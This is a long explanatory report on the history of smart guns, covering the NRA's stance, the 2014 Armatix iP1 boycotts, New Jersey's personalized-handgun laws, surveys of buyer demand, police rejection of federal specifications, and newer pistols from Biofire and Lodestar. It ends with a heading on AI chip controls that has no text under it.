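Three months before the iP1 went on sale, NRA-ILA's *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013) stated that the NRA did not oppose new firearms technology but did oppose laws requiring "expensive, unreliable features". It also warned that smart guns could "mesh with the anti-gunner's agenda" by making a ban on other guns possible. A later NRA-ILA statement added that Americans should be free to acquire smart guns.

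There is no good evidence that the NRA organized either protest. A spokesman told Fortune that none of its senior national officers had contacted Oak Tree, though he would not speak for all 500 employees and five million members. Raymond did not think the NRA was behind the attacks on him. The NRA's own position implied that the two dealers should be free to sell the gun, but it did nothing to defend that freedom, and it tweeted the news when Raymond backed down.

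The NRA's broadcasts were openly hostile to smart guns. *The National Rifle Association's Campaign To Stop Smart Guns* (2014), by Media Matters, a liberal group that often criticizes the NRA, documents several examples from that spring. On 7 May the host Cam Edwards told viewers that the iP1 failed about 10% of the time. Media Matters noted that a gun that unreliable would have had practically no chance of passing California's test, although the iP1 did even worse in the NRA's own range session. A guest predicted that the government would put GPS trackers in guns. NRA News also helped spread a story that the attorney general, Eric Holder, wanted "gun tracking bracelets". Holder had been describing a gun that works with a bracelet and had said nothing about tracking.

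The best evidence that the NRA was not set on destroying the iP1 is that it delayed publishing its range test of the gun. According to NRA-ILA, America's 1st Freedom held the review back because readers might have mistaken it for opposition to the technology itself, at a time when critics were accusing the NRA of blocking smart guns. NRA-ILA released the results in November 2015, after CBS's 60 Minutes and other media had taken up smart guns again. (The magazine's online version is dated 8 August 2014, but NRA-ILA was still calling the review unpublished 15 months later.) A writer for The Truth About Guns was surprised that the NRA had held it back for a year and a half. The delay had limited effect, because NRA broadcasters had told their audience long before the release that the gun did not work.

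The NRA technically kept to its position, since it didn't seek a ban on smart guns or call for a boycott. But gun owners who followed its media heard that smart guns were unreliable and could lead to confiscation, so they didn't need the NRA to tell them to oppose a shop that sold one.

### Weinberg's offer and the attorney general's finding

On 2 May, the day after Raymond's reversal, Loretta Weinberg, by then majority leader of the New Jersey Senate, told MSNBC that she would move to repeal her law if the NRA would "get out of the way" of the development, manufacture and sale of smart guns, according to Guns.com's *NJ Senate Leader offers to rescind smart gun law* (2014). Stephen Teret, who had helped to draft the law, also thought New Jersey might now do better to rely on the market. Chris Cox replied that the NRA was interested in "a full repeal".

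The deal had little chance. The NRA maintained that it was not obstructing smart guns, so accepting would have meant admitting that it had been. It also could not promise that its members, or other gun owners, would leave the next dealer alone. Weinberg could not guarantee the votes for repeal. NRA-ILA later called her condition disingenuous. In the autumn of 2015, Lesley Stahl of 60 Minutes asked Weinberg whether the gun lobby would let smart guns go forward if New Jersey repealed the law completely, and she said no. If she was right, she had little to gain from the bargain. She told Fortune she was considering a replacement law that would only require dealers to stock at least one smart gun.

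In November 2014 New Jersey's acting attorney general issued the report that the Brady Center had sued for. The attorney general's office found that the iP1 was not a personalized handgun, because anyone could fire it while it was enabled and within 10 inches of the watch. The office therefore did not need to consider whether the pistol was reliable.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the law, which lists radio tags among the technologies that could qualify. Any gun that checks only for a nearby token has the same weakness, so by that reasoning a radio-tag gun would need some further way to recognize its user. The finding was still a defensible reading of "may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user", and it suited a state that was in no hurry to ban ordinary handguns. The Brady Center dropped its suit and said it was pleased that the state was finally issuing reports.

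If the attorney general had published this reading a year earlier, Oak Tree and Engage could have told their critics that selling the iP1 would not trigger New Jersey's smart-gun law. Some protesters would have objected anyway, but Raymond could have answered the complaint he found most persuasive.

### Armatix's losses and restructuring

Armatix was losing money before it approached an American dealer. Its accounts appear to show losses of €11 million in 2011 and €3 million in 2012, according to *Smart gun leader is in chapter-11 style restructuring* (Parloff, 2015). At about $1.35 to the euro, the combined loss is roughly what 10,000 iP1s and watches would bring in at full retail price, before manufacturing costs. The company would have needed to sell well in the United States to recover the money, but the boycotts left it selling through a website in Nebraska.

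Mauch left Armatix abruptly on 20 April 2015. He told the Washington Post that he had resigned because he did not want to sue or attack the gun industry, but a lawyer for Armatix said the company had released him "for internal reasons". A month later Armatix confirmed that it had entered a restructuring in Germany similar to US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, though a spokesperson said this was "not an insolvency proceeding". The company was due to show its technology to police in New Rochelle, New York, on 21 May, but the custodian in charge of its finances refused to pay for the trip.

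The company was counting on the iP9, a 9mm pistol meant to meet police and military specifications. It would have answered the complaint about the iP1's calibre, and private buyers might have trusted the electronics if a police force had adopted it. But New Jersey's law would still have been in place, and a better smart gun was more likely than the iP1 to qualify under it and set off the ban.

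## What surveys show about demand for smart guns, 1997 to 2026

The iP1 reached so few shops that its sales are weak evidence of what gun buyers want. The main alternative is surveys, in which between 14% and 60% of respondents have expressed interest in buying a smart gun. Differences between the questions probably explain most of that range. Johns Hopkins researchers used the same survey company in 2015 and 2016, and found that 43% of gun owners were interested the first year and 18% the second.

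### Support for a law in the 1990s

The earliest public-health polls measured support for a government requirement that guns be smart guns, not willingness to buy them. In autumn 1996 the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago telephoned a random sample of adults for a survey designed with the Johns Hopkins gun policy centre. In that survey, 68% wanted all new handguns personalized so that only their legitimate owners could fire them (Smith 1997, *1996 National Gun Policy Survey of the National Opinion Research Center*). Three years later, support was 63% (Smith 2000, *1999 National Gun Policy Survey of the National Opinion Research Center*).

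Support was much lower when the question included a cost. In 1999, 34% would pay $50 in taxes to enforce a law allowing only personalized guns to be sold. Childproof handguns were also more popular than personalized ones, with 86% in favour in both years. In 1999 the pollsters described childproof handguns as guns that "cannot be fired by a young child's small hands", a standard that a stiff trigger can meet without electronics.

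These figures are weak evidence of demand, because people can favour a rule about a product they will never buy. In the 1999 survey, 60% of respondents had no gun at home.

### The NSSF poll and the "childproof" question

In October 2013, a month before customers tried the iP1 at Oak Tree, McKeon & Associates polled about 1,200 adults by phone for the NSSF. Only 20% were very or somewhat familiar with efforts to develop a gun that fires only for particular people. According to NSSF's *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016), the interviewers told people that such guns would use biometrics or radio tags and run on batteries. After hearing this, 74% thought the guns would be unreliable and 16% thought they would be reliable. CIO's *Most Americans support smart gun adoption, survey finds* reports that 4% said they would buy one, 10% were somewhat likely to, 18% were unlikely to, and 64% said they would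 not.

Accounts of the poll differ slightly on the share of respondents who would not or probably would not buy a smart gun. Bearing Arms' *81% of Americans reject so-called "smart gun" technology* (2013) gives 74%, but the shares for the two answers, 18% and 64%, add up to 82%. Since 74% is also the share who doubted the technology's reliability, someone may have copied the wrong number.

The sample may also have contained too many gun owners. Bearing Arms reports that 84% of owners and 60% of non-owners doubted the guns' reliability. For those figures to average 74%, about 58% of the sample must have been owners. Gallup found that 30% of Americans personally owned a gun in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. But this difference cannot explain most of the low demand. Even if every likely buyer in the poll was a non-owner,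 adjusting the sample to 30% owners would raise the share of likely buyers from 14% to only about 24%.

In January 2015, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northeastern universities asked 3,949 adults online how willing they would be to buy a gun described as childproof if they were buying a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016) reports that 58.8% were willing or very willing, 18.2% unwilling and 23% undecided. Among gun owners, 42.8% were willing, 24.2% unwilling and 33% undecided.

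The American Journal of Public Health published the results in January 2016. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2016), the university claimed that the results debunked the industry's argument that smart guns had no market. "There's a market out there," Stephen Teret, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times.

Part of the gap between 14% and 59% exists because the 2015 question asked people to imagine buying a gun. Someone who doesn't want any gun will tell a pollster that they are unlikely to buy a smart one, but may well be willing to pick a childproof one in an imagined purchase. The 2015 question therefore measured a preference between guns among people who mostly had no plans to buy one, while the NSSF's figure also reflects how many people want a gun at all.

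The NSSF objected to the new survey on the grounds that people who answer polls online are unusually comfortable with technology, that there was no sign the respondents had learned how the guns would work or what they would cost, and that the word "childproof" all but guaranteed a favourable answer. The last objection is the most serious. The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence, also noted that the survey had not asked about "smart guns" as such. Polls in the 1990s had already found childproofing more popular than personalization, and the word implies that the lock works, which many buyers doubt. The NSSF's own poll was biased against smart guns if people heard about the batteries before they answered the question about buying. The objection to online polling is weaker, because Johns Hopkins' next survey was also online and found far less interest.

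### Adding $300 to the price

For that survey, Johns Hopkins researchers held focus groups with gun owners in Texas, then used what they heard to write questions for 1,444 owners nationwide. Science 2.0's *Most gun owners support personalized smart guns once they actually work* dates the fieldwork to March and April 2016, and the results appeared only in 2019. The Trace's *Gun owners support smart guns but few would buy them* reports that 79% of owners supported dealers stocking smart guns alongside conventional ones, but only 19% (18% in Biometric Update) were extremely or somewhat likely to pay an extra $300 for one. About 70% worried about reliability and more than half about the cost. Only 48% had heard of smart guns before, according to KUNC's *Very few gun owners want to buy a smart gun* (2019).

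NSSF (2019) welcomed the survey as confirmation of its own 2013 poll. It compared the 5% of owners who were "very likely" to buy with the 14% in its poll who were very or somewhat likely. Comparing the same answers gives 5% and 4% for "very likely", and about 18% and 14% when "somewhat likely" is included. These results are close, although the newer survey covered only gun owners and the 2013 poll covered all adults. The sponsors' views therefore explain less of the difference between surveys than they seem to. Johns Hopkins got a much higher figure than the industry when it asked about a childproof gun without giving a price, but a similar figure when it named one.

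The price may not explain the whole drop from 43% to 18% among owners, because the researchers also stopped calling the gun childproof, specified radio tags and asked how likely people were to buy. *Do Americans want to buy 'smart' guns?* (Wallace, 2017) helps to separate these changes. In February 2016 Wallace, a criminologist at Pennsylvania State University, surveyed 261 gun owners and 263 non-owners online. The survey defined smart guns without using the word "childproof". It told people to suppose they were buying a firearm and the technology was available, and asked them "which type of firearm would you purchase?" They could choose a smart gun or a traditional one, or say they were unsure or would never consider buying a gun.

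About 46% of owners chose the smart gun, so the word "childproof" probably doesn't explain why owners' interest was above 40% the year before. The price and the stricter question about likelihood are better explanations for the drop. The sample was not nationally representative, and with 261 owners the margin of error is about six points.

Two later polls found higher interest. Morning Consult's *Smart Guns Have Been Under Development for Decades* (2022) reports on a survey about using smart guns, and Premise's *Poll Reveals 60% of Gun Owners Interested in Purchasing Biometric Smart Guns* (2023) reports on a survey of 2,757 people who owned a gun, had owned one, lived with an owner or were open to owning one. The table compares gun owners' answers.

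| Survey | Fieldwork | What the pollster asked owners | Extra cost mentioned | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northeastern | January 2015 | Willing to buy a "childproof" gun, if buying a new one | none | 43% |
| Wallace | February 2016 | Would choose a smart gun or a traditional one | none | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins | March–April 2016 | Likely to buy a personalized gun | $300 | 18–19% |
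| Morning Consult | 2022 | Comfortable using a smart gun | none reported | 55% |
| Premise | March 2023 | Interested in buying a biometric smart gun | none reported | 60% |

The last two rows are weak evidence of growing demand, because people can be comfortable using a smart gun, or say they are "interested" in one, without intending to buy it. Premise also recruited its respondents through its own smartphone app, so the NSSF's complaint about respondents who are at ease with technology applies more strongly to its survey than to the Johns Hopkins one. Nobody appears to have repeated the $300 question. Biometric Update was still relying on the ten-year-old Johns Hopkins figures when Lodestar put its $979.99 fingerprint pistol on the market in March 2026.

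### The missing choice experiment

A choice experiment would give a better estimate. In one, researchers show each person a series of choices between products, vary the features and prices at random, and work out from the answers how much people would pay for each feature. No one seems to have published one on smart guns. The closest evidence on price is the Johns Hopkins question and the NSSF's finding that a majority would pay no premium.

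Moshary, Shapiro and Drango (2023), in *Preferences for Firearms and Their Implications for Regulation*, used this method to study demand for handguns, rifles and shotguns. They acknowledge that people may overstate their intention to buy when no money is at stake, so they compared their results with FBI background checks. Their model predicted just over 37 million gun purchases in 2020, and the FBI processed 39.7 million checks that year. It predicted that 65% of purchases would be handguns, compared with 60% of the checks. People can evidently answer such questions sensibly about guns they know, but they may not be able to do so about an electronic lock they have never tried.

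They found that demand for guns in general responded little to price, but that demand for handguns responded most, and that people who might buy a first gun were more sensitive to price than those who already had one. People without guns are also the most likely to say they would choose a smart gun. A $300 premium would raise the price of a $600 Glock by half, which could put off many of the buyers smart guns attract.

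In *Survey of Firearm Storage Practices and Preferences Among Parents and Caregivers*, 294 people with guns and children used a sliding scale to show how much they would pay for each of five gun-locking devices, including a fingerprint lockbox. Adding a smart gun to such a list would show how many parents prefer it to an ordinary pistol in a good lockbox, probably its strongest competitor.

### Who says they would buy

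In Wallace's survey, 62% of non-owners preferred a smart gun, compared with 46% of owners. In Morning Consult's survey, 39% of non-owners were comfortable using one, compared with 55% of owners. The results are compatible, because many non-owners would presumably be uncomfortable using any gun but would choose the one with a lock if they had to.

Owners of several types of gun were the least interested. In the 2015 survey, 35.5% of them were willing to buy a childproof gun, compared with 48.4% of people who owned only rifles or shotguns and 54.9% of those who owned only handguns. This matters for sales because 3% of Americans own half of the guns, according to an estimate Wallace cites. If people who buy many guns avoid smart guns, these guns' share of purchases will be smaller than the share of owners who say they are interested.

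Women were more interested than men in both surveys. The gap was small in 2015, at 62% of women to 55.5% of men, but Wallace found men less than half as likely as women to prefer a smart gun. *College student attitudes towards smart guns* (2018) reports that about half of students preferred smart guns, with more support from women and liberals. The students did not rank cost as a major concern.

Political ideology made less difference than the boycotts might suggest. Liberals were the most willing in 2015, at 71.4%, but conservatives (55.7%) were about as willing as moderates (55.8%). In Premise's poll, 52% of Republican gun owners were interested. Attitudes to guns did matter in Wallace's study, where people who agreed with statements such as "My community would be safer if more people owned guns" were less likely to choose a smart gun.

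Armatix had parents in mind as customers, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are more willing than others to buy a smart gun. In 2015, 65% of people with children at home were willing to buy one, compared with 56.3% of others. Wallace found no significant difference. The word "childproof" may have attracted parents in the 2015 survey, or Wallace may have missed a real difference, since a nine-point gap could easily go undetected in a sample of 524. In the student survey, protecting children was a much less prominent theme than who could fire the gun.

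The surveys have less data on people's reasons for owning a gun. Premise found that 58% of those who personally carry a loaded firearm were interested in smart guns, and Wallace found that owners who had been victims were more likely to prefer one. Both groups probably think about self-defence more than most owners do, so they should be especially worried about a false rejection, yet many still liked the idea. New gun owners may also be promising customers. *Differences Between New and Long-Standing US Gun Owners* (Wertz, Azrael and colleagues, 2018) found that they were more often liberal than long-standing owners and more often owned guns only for protection.

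### Careful buyers and households at risk

The Johns Hopkins survey gives some support to Stevenson's argument that careless owners are the least likely to buy a smart gun. M3 India's *Desirability of personalized guns among current gun owners* (2019) reports that owners who stored all their guns safely were 50% more likely than other owners to say they were likely to buy one. Cassandra Crifasi, a co-author of the study, concluded that campaigners should concentrate on measures such as safe storage.

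Owners who store their guns carelessly are moderately less likely than careful owners to want a smart gun. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Over 1 in 3 Adults in Households With Guns Do Not Store* reports that in a 2025 survey, 37% of people with guns at home did not keep all of them locked up. If that is roughly the share of careless owners, and 18% of all owners are likely buyers, then about 14% of careless owners and 21% of careful ones would be likely to buy. Careless owners would still make up about 28% of the customers. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys probably define safe storage differently, but it suggests that smart guns would reach some risky households, though fewer than if both groups were equally likely to buy.

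Premise's results are more encouraging. Among people living with a loaded, generally accessible gun, 70% were interested in learning more about a biometric gun, and 48% of this group had children at home. But the Johns Hopkins question about paying $300 is a stricter test of demand than a question about interest in learning more.

Stevenson shares the NSSF's worry that careful buyers could become less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If a buyer stops using a safe, the gun's lock only replaces a precaution they were already taking.

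A smart gun's lock does not protect against suicide by an authorized user. Moshary and colleagues note that 54% of the more than 45,000 gun deaths in the United States in 2020 were suicides, and that the overwhelming majority of gun suicides involve handguns. The published results don't seem to relate interest in smart guns to the buyer's risk of suicide. But the strong interest among non-owners lends support to the Violence Policy Center's old objection that smart guns would attract people who would not otherwise have a gun.

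### Predicting sales and protests

Even the cautious Johns Hopkins figures imply large sales if people do what they say. According to Biometric Update, the industry made about 8.1 million handguns available to the American market in 2023. An 18% share would have been nearly 1.5 million smart guns that year, and a 5% share about 400,000. Biometric Update illustrated the possible size of the market with a 1% share, or roughly 82,000 guns. Smart guns have been on sale again since 2023, but there is no widely accepted public count of buyers, so nobody can yet say how far stated interest overstates demand.

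Stated interest almost certainly overstates demand, because respondents can say "somewhat likely" without spending the hundreds of dollars a pistol costs. Many respondents also have no settled opinion. In 2022, 56% of adults told Morning Consult that they had heard "nothing at all" about smart guns, so they were judging a product from a sentence or two in a questionnaire. Their views might improve if a friend's smart gun worked well at the range, or worsen sharply after one widely shared video of a smart gun failing to recognize its authorized user.

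Surveys are even less useful for predicting organized opposition. Two years after protesters forced Andy Raymond to drop the iP1, 79% of owners supported dealers stocking both kinds of gun. But the survey question presented smart guns as an extra choice, whereas Raymond's callers expected them to replace ordinary handguns in New Jersey. Raymond remembered perhaps 4,000 calls and emails in a day. If each came from a different person, that is about one in 19,000 of the country's roughly 75 million gun owners, and a survey of 1,444 would probably include none of them. A dealer deciding whether to stock a smart gun has to consider how angry that small group would be, which a poll that counts every owner equally cannot measure.

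## From mandate to voluntary sale, 2016 to 2026

After the boycotts of 2014, many supporters of smart guns hoped the police would adopt the technology. They believed private buyers would not trust it until officers or soldiers carried it, according to Fortune (2015). Protesters could also do much less harm to a government agency than to a gun shop.

In January 2016 President Obama tried to use federal purchasing to get smart guns started. The White House's *Promoting Smart Gun Technology* (2016) gave the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security 90 days to write a research strategy for getting the technology into real use. Obama also told them to consider asking for smart gun technology when they bought firearms, if that suited their operational needs. The federal government buys more guns than anyone else in the country, so a federal order could make a large difference, according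 to Fortune (2016).

### The police refuse to go first

The departments published their plan in April. Police agencies would describe the smart pistol they needed, manufacturers would try to build it, and agencies would make "voluntary commitments" to use it. According to the National Association of Police Organizations (NAPO, 2016), an agency that signed up would have to buy smart guns for a small group of officers. The Justice Department would help pay for them from an existing grant programme.

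Police groups objected before anyone had written a specification. Police Magazine reported that James Pasco, executive director of the Fraternal Order of Police, called the smart gun "a concept more than it is a technology" and said he knew nobody who had seen one in commercial use. He did not want officers to be guinea pigs. Media Matters' *Politico Report On Obama's Smart Gun Plan Doesn't Disclose Smart Gun Critic* claimed that Pasco had received money from the gun industry, which would be a reason to discount his opinion, but other police representatives reacted in much the same way.

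In August the National Institute of Justice invited federal, state and local agencies to Washington to discuss a draft. NAPO, which represents more than 241,000 officers, says it and others "strongly pushed back". They argued that no data showed smart guns would reduce gun violence, and that the money would come out of safety gear and other programmes. NAPO's director, Bill Johnson, said there was no demand for the technology and the administration wanted to create a market at the expense of rank-and-file officers. NAPO was not neutral, but the Justice Department later gave a similar account of the meeting.

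The National Institute of Justice released the final specifications in November 2016, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Officers had to be able to fire with either hand, with or without gloves, and as quickly as they could fire the same pistol without a lock. The lock could not make any sound or show visible light. If it malfunctioned, the gun still had to be able to fire. The iP1, which showed a green light when ready and stayed locked when its battery was dead, would not have qualified.

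The gun also had to fire if it detected someone jamming its signal, so a thief with a jammer might be able to unlock a stolen police pistol. NSSF's *Much Ado about Nearly Nothing in the End* (2016) pointed out a similar problem with the malfunction rule. The new specifications put the officer's ability to fire ahead of keeping a thief from firing, as Colt had earlier.

The reliability limit was one failure in 2,000 rounds. The draft had also required that the lock never fail, which one commenter called an impossibly high standard, since the rest of the pistol could fail occasionally. The final version applied the limit to the pistol as a whole. The test used six pistols and allowed 30 failures in 60,000 rounds. This was lenient on the lock because only 6,000 of those rounds began with a fresh draw from a holster. If the lock rejected the officer once in 250 draws, which is too often for an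 officer to rely on in a fight, it would cause about 24 failures, and the pistol could still pass if it had few others.

No agency had to buy smart guns, and the NSSF predicted that none would. In April 2018 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, asked what had come of the plan. In its reply, which accompanies Markey (2018), the Justice Department said it knew of no federal, state or local agency that was buying smart guns or intended to, and it understood that nobody made one specifically for the police. It added that state and local forces had not raised the subject as a high priority, and that the 2016 meeting had produced a "skeptical response".

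The government had also launched a competition in 2015 to test how well existing smart guns worked, but halted it in August 2016 after few developers came forward. The National Institute of Justice's *Gun Safety Technology* (2013), a web page that the institute kept updating, confirms that nobody won and that the later rounds never took place. The competition could have produced the independent reliability data that Greene had looked for in 2013.

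### New Jersey replaces the ban

In 2016, Governor Chris Christie vetoed Weinberg's milder bill, which would only have required dealers to stock a smart gun. He accused the Legislature of trying to make the state as "inhospitable" to gun owners as possible, according to CBS News' *New Jersey Gov. Phil Murphy Signs Bill Aimed At Making Smart Guns*. The veto left the 2002 law in force, with its much harsher threat to ordinary handguns.

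Christie's successor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar bill on 16 July 2019. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) removed the threat of a ban and created a seven-member commission to approve smart guns and keep a public list of them. Within 60 days of the first gun joining the list, every licensed dealer in the state must:

- offer at least one listed model and display it where customers can easily see it
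- post the list, with a sign explaining what smart guns do that other handguns don't
- take orders for any other gun on the list

A dealer who sells the last smart gun in stock has 21 days to order another. The State Police must inspect each dealer at least once every two years. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and $1,000 for a second, and a third can lead to a six-month suspension. At current prices, the first fine is less than the price of a smart gun. An earlier draft would have allowed exemptions for some dealers and automatically exempted shops that sold no handguns, but lawmakers deleted those clauses. Read literally, the law would require even a shop that sells only shotguns to offer a smart pistol.

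Under the 2002 law, a company could start the countdown to a ban just by delivering a pistol to a dealer in another state. Now someone has to apply to the commission, submit the gun for testing and pay for the tests. At most, the state's dealers then have to stock a smart gun, so gun owners elsewhere have much less reason to stop a company from selling one.

The new law is also more favorable to guns that use tokens. The old definition, under which New Jersey had rejected the iP1, covered only guns that nobody but a recognized user could fire. The new one requires a gun to be "reasonably resistant" to use by anyone else, and it expressly allows for a separate device that the user needs to fire it. A pistol that is unlocked by a watch might now qualify, though the commission would have to decide how much resistance is reasonable.

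Gun-rights groups opposed the replacement too. Scott Bach, who had fought the 2002 law, said that "swapping one failed mandate for another" would doom smart guns. NRA-ILA argued that if a state has to force shops to sell something, there is probably no market for it. That was a fair point about the iP1, but the dealers who backed down in 2014 did so because of protests, not a lack of customers. A legal duty could protect a dealer like Andy Raymond, who could tell angry callers that he had no choice.

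### A list with no known guns

The commission started very slowly. The law gave the governor six months to appoint its members, but the New Jersey Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission* (2021), is dated 15 April 2021, 21 months after Murphy signed the law. The commission's *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2022) record a meeting in February 2022, and NRA-ILA says the commission began to meet that year.

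In July 2023, four years after the signing, the commission adopted its standards. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* (2023) summarizes them. Manufacturers must show that the personalization technology is reliable, that the gun has features to avoid accidental discharge or damage, and that it complies with state and federal law. The commission still had to design the tests and an application form.

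NRA-ILA's *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (2023) counted nine requirements, three of them taken straight from the statute. It complained that none dealt with the faults its testers had found in the iP1, and it mocked a rule that firing must not make the gun "physically deform or deteriorate", since every gun wears out. A limit on how often the lock may reject its owner would matter more to buyers, but neither the old statute nor the new one sets one, so it would have to come from the commission's own tests.

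No gun appears to have made the list, so seven years after New Jersey replaced the ban, the dealers' new duty has probably never applied to anyone. In August 2026 Giffords, a gun-control group, still described the duty in its summary of the law as one that would begin with the first listing, and it named no approved model. Biometric Update implied in 2026 that dealers already had to stock an approved model, but it didn't name one either.

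Part of the reason is that Biofire, which makes the most obvious candidate, doesn't want its pistol on the list. Kai Kloepfer, its chief executive, said in 2023 that he had no intention of submitting it. He opposed mandates of any kind and thought that forcing extra work on gun shops would turn them against the technology. But the law allows a "manufacturer or other entity" to apply, so a campaign group could in principle buy the pistol, submit it and pay for the tests without Kloepfer's agreement. If the commission approved it, every dealer in New Jersey would have to offer a smart gun, and Biofire would be at the centre of the kind of dispute it had tried to avoid.

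### The new pistols

Kloepfer started work on a smart gun as a high-school student, after a gunman attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. He later dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and raised more than $37 million, according to NBC News' *America's first biometric 'smart gun' is finally here. Will it work?*. That is about three times the roughly $12 million in public money that NJIT, Smith & Wesson and FN together spent on their smart guns, before adjusting for inflation.

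Biofire began taking pre-orders in April 2023, at $1,499. That week its prototype twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters, as Reuters reported in *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*, carried by Dawn. At other times the pistol fired and the face recognition seemed to work. Kloepfer said that the electronics were fully tested and blamed prototype mechanical parts. Verdict reported that deliveries could begin by the end of the year, but Biofire announced its first shipments to customers on 6 August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). The delay of about seven months was modest for the field, where NJIT's gun, due in 2008, never reached a shop.

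Lodestar, a company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, was promoting a smart gun by early 2022 and launched its 9mm LNK9 in March 2026 at $979.99. The pistol has a fingerprint reader in the grip and a PIN pad. It stores up to 50 fingerprints, which the owner manages over Bluetooth.

Free State Firearms returned to the problem Sandia had started with. It supplied a pistol with a radio token to the sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, where deputies carry it while transporting prisoners. Police1's *RFID firearms* reports the company's claim that this is among the first known operational uses of a smart gun by an American police agency. Prisoner transport is a sensible place to begin because the deputy sits close to someone with a strong motive to grab the gun. But as with other token guns, the lock may not help while the prisoner is still close to the deputy.

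| Pistol | Price | What unlocks it | Radio link | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armatix iP1 (2014) | $1,798 with watch | PIN, then a nearby watch | To the watch | An unknown number through a Nebraska dealer |
| Biofire (2023) | $1,499 | Fingerprint or face | None, according to the company | "Thousands", according to the company |
| Lodestar LNK9 (2026) | $979.99 | Fingerprint or PIN | Bluetooth | No figure published |
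| Free State Firearms | Not reported | Nearby radio token | To the token | One sheriff's office |

Biofire's and Lodestar's pistols address several of the old complaints. Both are 9mm, which answers the charge that smart guns are too weak for self-defence. Each has a second way to unlock it if a wet or dirty finger defeats the sensor, though a person facing an intruder may not have time to type a PIN. An owner can store 50 fingerprints, enough to enrol a spouse and use either hand, which meets two of Bach's objections to the 2002 law.

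Both companies also keep the biometric data on the gun. Many owners feared that smart guns would help the government compile a register, and a fingerprint that never leaves the pistol can't be part of one. In 2023 NRA-ILA was still criticizing the iP1 for what it called a "kill switch". Lodestar says that its gun doesn't need a remote server to recognize anyone and that nobody can disable it from a distance. Biofire's answer is more convincing, because its gun, as the company describes it, has no wireless link for an attacker to exploit. Lodestar's buyers have to trust that the Bluetooth connection does only what the company says. Few owners could check either claim themselves, and the researcher who beat the iP1's lock in 2017 gave them reason to want an independent test.

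### What rests on the makers' word

There is very little independent evidence of how well these pistols work. Emily Post News' *Smart Gun CEO* reports that Kloepfer promised to release the failure rate of Biofire's biometrics before customers had to pay. Biometric Update's 2026 article on the market gives no failure rate for any smart gun. Real County's sheriff said his office had tested its pistol thoroughly and that it had performed "exactly as advertised", but the report doesn't give the number of rounds fired, draws or rejections.

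California lists Biofire's gun both as a certified handgun and as an approved safety device. Massachusetts added a "Smart Gun", probably Biofire's, to its list of approved firearms in February 2025. These approvals show that a smart gun can meet the requirements of two of the strictest states, but they don't prove the gun is reliable. California also approved the iP1, which could barely fire a full magazine in the NRA's test.

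Sales are just as uncertain. Biofire told NBC News that it had "thousands" of paid customers. If that means 5,000, the total would equal about 0.06% of the handguns the industry made available in 2023, a far smaller share than the surveys had suggested.

Biometric Update cites, with a warning, a market-research estimate that American smart-gun sales were worth $87.8 million in 2024. At Biofire's price, that would be more than 58,000 pistols, but the company only started shipping to customers in August of that year. The estimate must include other products or be badly wrong.

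### Whether the 2002 law held smart guns back

Murphy blamed the 2002 law for the enormous pressure on gun makers not to research smart guns. Weinberg, its sponsor, also came to think that it had done the opposite of what she intended. The NRA agrees with them, which is rare in this debate. But all three had reasons to favor this explanation, since Murphy and Weinberg wanted to replace the law and the NRA wanted to discredit mandates.

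If the ban was the main obstacle, its repeal in 2019 should have brought more companies into the market and made gun owners more willing to accept smart guns. More companies did enter. Armatix had struggled to keep one smart pistol on sale under the old law, but within four years of the repeal, Lodestar, Biofire and another start-up, SmartGunz, were each promoting one.

The timing doesn't prove that the repeal brought them in. Kloepfer began about seven years before it and carried on after the threats of 2014, so the law did not deter him, though it may have made investors more cautious. The technology had also improved. NJIT had to invent its own hand recognition and never got far beyond 97%, while a designer in the 2020s could use fingerprint and face sensors that phone makers had spent years making small and cheap. With better sensors and $37 million, Biofire could have produced its pistol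 even if New Jersey had kept the law.

The police offer a better test, because the 2002 law exempted them. An agency that bought smart guns had no reason to fear losing its ordinary pistols under that law, and a boycott could not ruin it. Yet police groups turned the technology down in 2016, mainly because they thought it was unproven and expensive. Politics may also have played a part, since NAPO suspected that Obama wanted to use officers to create a market. But the ban cannot explain why police refused to buy even though they were exempt and federal grants were available. FN and Smith & Wesson had also run into technical trouble even with public funding.

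It is harder to tell whether gun owners have become more accepting. There seems to have been no repeat of the threats against Raymond, but Biofire took pre-orders itself, so protesters had no single shop to target. The NRA's tone has changed a little. In 2023 it quoted Kloepfer's refusal to apply to New Jersey's commission and used it against the state, treating a smart-gun maker as a kind of ally. But it still told readers they had good reason to be wary of the product. In 2026 Biometric Update was still reporting fears about reliability and regulation.

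New Jersey also never gave up on mandates altogether, so the repeal was not a clean test. Kloepfer's refusal shows that even a mild stocking rule can affect a company's plans. In 2018, Markey was sponsoring a federal bill that would eventually have required smart guns. Massachusetts's Emerging Firearms Tech Commission met in 2025 and attached both of New Jersey's laws to its *Final Report*. Someone who opposed smart guns in 2014 for fear of where they would lead could reasonably hold the same view today.

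The new pistols all come from start-ups, although large gun makers have had seven years without the threat of New Jersey's ban. Keane's warning about lawsuits over models without a lock may help explain why the large makers have not released their own. They may also have looked at Biofire's sales and decided they could wait.

The 2002 law probably did real damage, but mostly by hindering sales. It gave protesters a good reason to stop the first shop from selling smart guns, and it made an early launch riskier for any company that also sold other guns. It does not explain the years of failed prototypes or why the police refused to adopt smart guns. Since 2019, companies have been able to sell smart guns without threatening anyone's access to ordinary handguns, and at least two have done so. Neither has published the failure rate that police and private buyers have been asking about since the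 1990s.

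## Resistance to location checks and other controls on AI chips, 2024 to December 2026

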